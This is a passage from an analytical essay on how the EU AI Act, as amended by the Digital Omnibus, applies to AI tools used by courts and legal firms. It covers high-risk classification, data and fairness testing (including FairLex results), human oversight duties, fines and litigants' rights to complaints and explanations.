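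This works well for a package from a single company but is harder to apply when a court buys a fact-extraction tool from one company and a drafting tool from another, because neither company may have intended the combination. If the court connects the two and puts the result into service under its own name, it seems to be the provider of a combined system. If a judge copies the extracted facts into the drafting tool, there may be no combined system to classify. The drafting tool is still high-risk, but the extraction tool could remain exempt even though its mistakes end up in the draft.

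### Automatic case allocation in Poland

Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini gave the Polish system that randomly assigns cases to judges as their example of a task that is hard to classify. Recital 40 of the Commission's proposal excluded from the high-risk category "purely ancillary administrative activities" that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as administrative tasks and the allocation of resources. Schwemer and colleagues accepted that this exclusion might cover assigning cases. But they noted that a fully automated system can still be biased, mistaken or opaque, which might justify treating it as high-risk.

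The legislators left the allocation of resources out of the corresponding list in recital 61 of the Act. This probably changes little, because the list still includes administrative tasks. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that point 8(a) does not cover a system that assigns cases by specialisation, workload or holiday schedule. Point 8(a) could apply if the system also assessed the case itself, for example to decide whether the court has jurisdiction or whether a panel should hear it. The Polish system does neither, as far as the paper describes it, so it would not be high-risk even if it counts as AI.

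The Commission's conclusion is right, but its reason is questionable. If judges differ in their views, the choice of judge can affect the result, and anyone who could steer cases to a chosen judge could influence it. A better reason is that choosing a judge does not involve researching, interpreting or applying the law, which are the tasks point 8(a) covers. The risks the paper describes are an argument for adding a new use case to the high-risk list.

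### How the list can grow

The Commission can add such a use case by a delegated act, a binding measure adopted under powers the legislators gave it. The Act, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, gives each of them three months to object. Either can extend this period by another three months, and an objection stops the measure. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, an annotated copy of the provision, lists 2 December 2027 as the date the power begins to apply to Annex III.

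The legislators kept the proposal's limits on the area and risk level of new use cases. They also allowed the Commission to modify use cases, and to remove them if the systems no longer pose significant risks and the overall level of protection does not fall.

Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini write that an addition to the justice area must be at least as risky as the systems in point 8(a). This is stricter than the risk condition in Article 7, which refers to the systems in Annex III as a whole. The Commission could therefore also compare a new justice use case with, say, a listed system in education or employment.

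To assess the risk, the Commission must consider factors such as whether people can opt out, how much power the deployer has over them, whether a human can override the system and whether the system has already caused harm. Litigants usually cannot opt out of case allocation, and they depend on the court, but staff can often correct a wrong assignment before the hearing. The case for adding allocation systems to the high-risk list would be stronger where the parties can't check how the system works, and much stronger with evidence of manipulation.

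Restricting the Commission to existing areas has a constitutional justification. EU law lets legislators delegate only changes to a law's "non-essential elements", and extending the high-risk rules to a new field is arguably an essential choice.

Schwemer and colleagues also find it peculiar that the recitals explain specific use cases as well as areas. The Commission can change the use cases, but only the legislators can change the recitals, so the two may become inconsistent. If the Commission added case allocation to Annex III, Recital 61 would still say that the high-risk category should not extend to administrative tasks, and a provider would certainly cite it to argue that its tool is not high-risk.

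This is less serious than it looks, because a recital cannot override a rule and the Commission could explain the new use case in the preamble to its delegated act. The legislators did much the same in the Omnibus, where they amended articles and annexes, added 47 recitals to explain the changes and left the old recitals as they were. But readers must then consult several preambles to understand one list.

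The Commission could also use its power to modify use cases to settle the dispute over "and". Once that power applies, the Commission could replace the word with "or" in point 8(a), provided it shows that the newly covered systems are risky enough. Unlike the guidelines, that change would bind providers and courts.

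## What would a high-risk legal tool have to do?

Suppose a court buys a tool that reads the parties' submissions and suggests how precedents apply. The tool is high-risk, so its provider and the court will both have duties once the rules apply in December 2027. Schwemer and colleagues concentrated on the duties concerning data, documentation and human oversight, which they thought most relevant to legal software.

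### Data that nobody could check

Article 10 of the proposal regulated the data that providers use to train, validate and test a model. Providers had to look for possible biases, and the data sets had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Schwemer and colleagues objected that no provider of a modern language model could verify that its data met this standard. Developers first train such a model to predict the next word or a missing word in text, then specialise it for a task. The text for the first stage can run to billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) in hundreds of languages. Nobody can read it all, and it is hard to say what a "complete" sample of human language would be.

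Knowledge bases such as Wikipedia raised a similar problem, because Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini could not tell whether these sources count as training data. If they do, the provider has to verify a vast number of entries, and if they don't, errors and biases enter the tool unchecked. The answer probably depends on how the tool uses them. Both the proposal and the Act define training data as data used to fit a model's parameters. An encyclopedia used to train the model therefore qualifies, but one that the finished tool only searches when answering a question is closer to input data. Under the Act, a deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative.

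Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini's last example was recommender systems, which keep learning from clicks and views. A provider can check the initial data by hand, but not what millions of users do afterwards. In a court, a search tool might learn to favour the precedents that judges already open most often, which could lead judges to open them even more.

The legislators softened the data rule. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, data sets must still be relevant, but they only have to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and as complete and error-free as possible. A provider may combine data sets to meet these standards. For systems that continue to learn, Article 15 separately requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later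 inputs.

This answers the objection that the law demanded the impossible, but it leaves open how much checking is enough. It also doesn't help a legal technology company that builds on another firm's language model and can't see the training text. Article 25(4) helps a little by requiring the supplier to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide.

### Testing outputs instead

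Schwemer and colleagues proposed that the law should "also (if not only)" regulate how models behave, by testing whether their outputs are biased against protected groups. They cited 2017 research by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues as evidence that a model can amplify bias in ways that are not evident from its data. Output tests would also let developers keep using very large data sets and encourage them to find ways to correct bias.

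Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini all later worked on a benchmark of this kind, *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022). The team assembled four collections of court cases and tested whether models performed equally well for different groups. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects both false alarms and missed cases and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The models were small by today's standards. The table gives the largest gap they found in each collection with ordinary training.

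| Cases | What the model predicts | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, about 11,000 | Which human rights articles the state violated | Central and Eastern European states, 70.2 | Other states, 48.7 |
| US Supreme Court, 9,262 | The subject area of the case | Organisations as respondents, 81.1 | Individuals as respondents, 74.9 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, over 85,000 | Whether the request succeeds, at least in part | Penal law, 83.4 | Public law, 56.9 |
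| Chinese criminal cases, about 100,000 | The severity of the crime, judged by the prison term | Beijing courts, 66.8 | Sichuan courts, 56.4 |

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Another of its tables implies a gap of about 17 points between the two groups of European states, not 21.5. The text also reports a gap of 16.2 points between male and female applicants in the human rights cases, but the scores, 54.4 for men and 60.6 for women, differ by 6.2.

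The results support Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini's doubts about regulating data alone. The group with the fewest training cases had the worst score for only four of the ten attributes that Chalkidis and colleagues examined. In the Swiss collection, public law had the most training cases and the lowest score. This may be because Swiss penal judgments are more uniform and therefore easier to predict. A provider could have collected many public law cases and still have sold a tool that was much less reliable for them.

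Gaps in performance between groups are easier to find than to close. Chalkidis and colleagues tried several training methods meant to equalize performance, and none did so consistently. One of them, group DRO, gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly. It raised the worst score among the three Swiss languages from 65.0 to 69.9. When the researchers applied it to areas of law, the gaps narrowed, but the average fell from 69.4 to 57.5 and even the worst group's score fell.

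A regulator who looked only at equality between groups would sometimes reward a provider for making its tool worse. In the US collection, a method that tries to remove group information from the model halved the small difference between liberal and conservative decisions, but also cut the average score from 78.1 to 41.0. Any output test therefore needs a minimum accuracy as well as a limit on disparity.

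A tool can also be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of mistakes about each. Chalkidis and colleagues mention COMPAS, a US system for predicting reoffending, which wrongly labelled black people as high-risk almost twice as often as white people. Its overall error rate was roughly the same for both groups, so comparing only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. It matters a great deal to litigants whether a tool's mistakes tend to favour them or their opponents.

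In three of the four collections, the "correct" answer is what a court decided, so a model that accurately reproduces past decisions scores well even if the judges treated a group unfairly. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are valid only relative to a particular legal framework. Their tests also require a fixed set of answers, so they don't suit a tool that drafts reasons or summarises case law, which can mislead a judge by leaving something out.

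Output tests are therefore a good addition to data rules but a poor replacement for them. The test cases must themselves be representative and correctly labelled, which brings back some of the work Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini hoped to avoid, though on a much smaller scale. The Act combines both approaches. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they set in advance, and declare the accuracy levels in the instructions. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but the Act doesn't prescribe a fairness score.

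### Sensitive data for correcting bias

Testing whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing which cases involve which group. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, political opinions and other "special categories". Schwemer and colleagues therefore welcomed Article 10(5) of the proposal, which allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to correct bias. Without it, developers would have needed explicit consent or a less certain argument based on public interest.

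The final text of the Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026) has since moved this rule from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended the permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A court could therefore test its own tool, and so could a company that sells contract review software to law firms, though Article 4a does not require either to do so.

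The European Parliament and Council explained that deployers' actions can also cause harmful bias, and that it can arise in systems that are not high-risk. They made the rule apply before the high-risk duties so that providers can prepare. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies had advised that sensitive data should still be processed only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported. The final text follows that advice. It prohibits using sensitive data if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be enough, and it requires anyone who uses sensitive data to restrict access to them and delete them afterwards.

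The rule also forbids giving other parties access to the data, which could make it hard for a court to hire an outside auditor. Ethnic origin is a special category under the GDPR, but *FairLex* did not test for it. The attributes it did test, such as gender, age, region and language, are not special categories.

### Documentation that a judge can use

The proposal required technical documentation to demonstrate compliance, automatic logs to make the system's operation traceable, and instructions that were "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to users". Schwemer and colleagues noted that a provider would have to assess how much its users know. This is hard for a court tool, because a judge may understand the law but not know what a macro-F1 score of 57 means.

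The Act keeps this standard and applies it to deployers. In the text from Osborne Clarke, the instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it, and the measures for human oversight. They must include performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". A provider might decide that this doesn't require it to tell the court that its tool is weaker in public law, although a judge would want to know.

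Most of the technical documentation is for the authorities. The provider must keep it available to them for ten years after putting the system on the market. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. A court should keep them longer, since an appeal may begin or continue after six months and the logs may be the best record of what the tool did.

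The Act already allowed small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, to provide simplified technical documentation, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". This should reduce the paperwork for many legal technology companies, though they still have to demonstrate compliance.

### Who has to oversee the tool?

Article 14 of the proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that people could oversee them effectively. Depending on the circumstances, the overseer had to be able to:

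- fully understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Schwemer and colleagues considered the draft Act's human oversight requirement far more detailed than the usual "human-in-the-loop lip service" in EU law, but noted that it demanded considerable technical knowledge. The draft required the overseer to fully understand the system's capacities and limitations. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so many legal tools could not have met that standard. Legislators have since lowered it to a realistic level: the overseer must "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as appropriate and proportionate.

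Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini thought that awareness of automation bias might be easier to achieve, and particularly relevant to systems that help prepare judgments. But awareness may not be enough. A judge with forty files to finish may know about automation bias and still approve a fluent draft too quickly. Article 14 requires the provider to help the judge remain aware of the bias, which is a much weaker requirement than preventing its effects.

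They also found that the proposal required the provider to make oversight possible but did not clearly oblige the user to carry it out. Users had to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system on that basis. A court using the system would therefore probably have to implement any oversight measures the instructions described, but vague instructions would leave its duty unclear.

The legislators largely closed this gap. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers "shall assign human oversight" to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a court can no longer argue that oversight is only the provider's concern. If a court has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend the system and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority.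 The Omnibus weakened the general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but left the more specific duty on human oversight unchanged.

Article 26 does not say how thoroughly the overseer must check an individual output. The Act requires verification by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. A court could therefore appoint a well-trained judge as overseer and still have little control over whether that judge reads the cited precedents. Deployers may organise their own staff and activities. Stricter checks would have to come from the provider's instructions, national law or the court itself.

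Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini also compared the proposal with an earlier leaked draft, in which an overseer could decide not to use the system "without any reason to fear negative consequences". The Commission dropped those words, and the legislators did not restore them. Article 26 comes close by requiring that overseers have authority and support, but it does not expressly protect a court clerk whose manager complains that ignoring the tool slows the work down.

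Oversight must cover risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as from intended use. Article 3(13) of the proposal defined such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Schwemer and colleagues wrote that the proposal did not further define the boundaries of this concept. They were partly right, because the definition repeats "reasonably foreseeable" without explaining it, which leaves the boundaries vague.

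### Standards and fines

An engineer can't test whether data are "sufficiently representative" without a more precise measure. Technical standards are supposed to help. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The high-risk rules were postponed partly because these standards were late, and by October 2026 the European standards organisations had published one of them.

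The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards, but these are for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and EU product laws, such as makers of medical devices. They will be of little help to a company that sells software to courts. Where no standard covers a requirement, the provider has to choose its own method and document it in its quality management system.

Schwemer and colleagues mention fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In the proposal, that maximum applied to banned practices and to breaches of the data rules, so the requirement they considered impossible was one of the most expensive to breach. Under Article 99 of the Act, the maximum for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extends this to small mid-caps.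 Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a court that neglects its duties might not face a fine.

### Duties for other legal tools

Some duties apply even if a tool is not high-risk. The proposal required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and Article 50 of the Act keeps this rule. A law firm's chatbot that answers tenants' questions would have to disclose that it is an AI system, but not how often it is wrong, which may matter more to the tenant.

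Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, with exceptions such as assistance with standard editing. The paper does not discuss this duty. The Omnibus gave providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. Software that drafts whole contracts may well be subject to this duty, even though it is outside the high-risk tier.

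Schwemer and colleagues expected the high-risk requirements to reach ordinary legal tools mainly through voluntary codes of conduct. They suggested that the lawmaker might not mind the uncertainty about which tools are high-risk, since the proposed Act encouraged providers of other tools to follow the same requirements voluntarily. Article 95 of the final Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) continues this approach by requiring the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the member states to encourage codes that apply some or all of the requirements to systems that are not high-risk.

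According to the law firm CMS, individual providers and deployers, or organisations that represent them, can draw up such codes. The codes should have clear objectives and ways to measure progress, and the Commission will assess their effect within two years of the Act's application. But the Act doesn't require anyone in legal technology to write or join one. A careful provider has little to gain if customers can't distinguish its product from a careless competitor's, so large law firms could do more by demanding accuracy figures before they buy.

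### What a litigant can demand

Schwemer, Tomada and Pasini were right that the proposal gave no new rights to people affected by AI systems, but the legislators added some. Deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A litigant should therefore learn that the court used the tool.

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. Authorities must take complaints "into account" in their surveillance work, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* page, but this does not guarantee the complainant a remedy. The legislators explain in the European Commission's *Recital 170* that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. A litigant who wants a different judgment still has to appeal.

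The AI Office supervises some systems and has its own complaint form, but complaints about other systems go to national authorities, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The AI Office has a general power over products whose provider also developed the underlying model, but the Omnibus excludes systems for the administration of justice from that power. Complaints about a court's tool will therefore normally go to a national authority, even if a large AI company supplied both the tool and the model.

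Article 86 is more useful to an individual litigant. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

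A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right to an explanation in Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR contains an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The overlap is probably smaller in court, since the GDPR right mainly concerns automated decisions and a judge normally makes the final decision. Judgments usually give reasons already, so the main benefit of Article 86 is an explanation of what the tool contributed. That explanation may be hard to obtain if the judge read the tool's analysis but says the decision was based on the case file alone. If the court used only an exempt search tool that missed the decisive precedent, Article 86 gives the losing party no right to an explanation.
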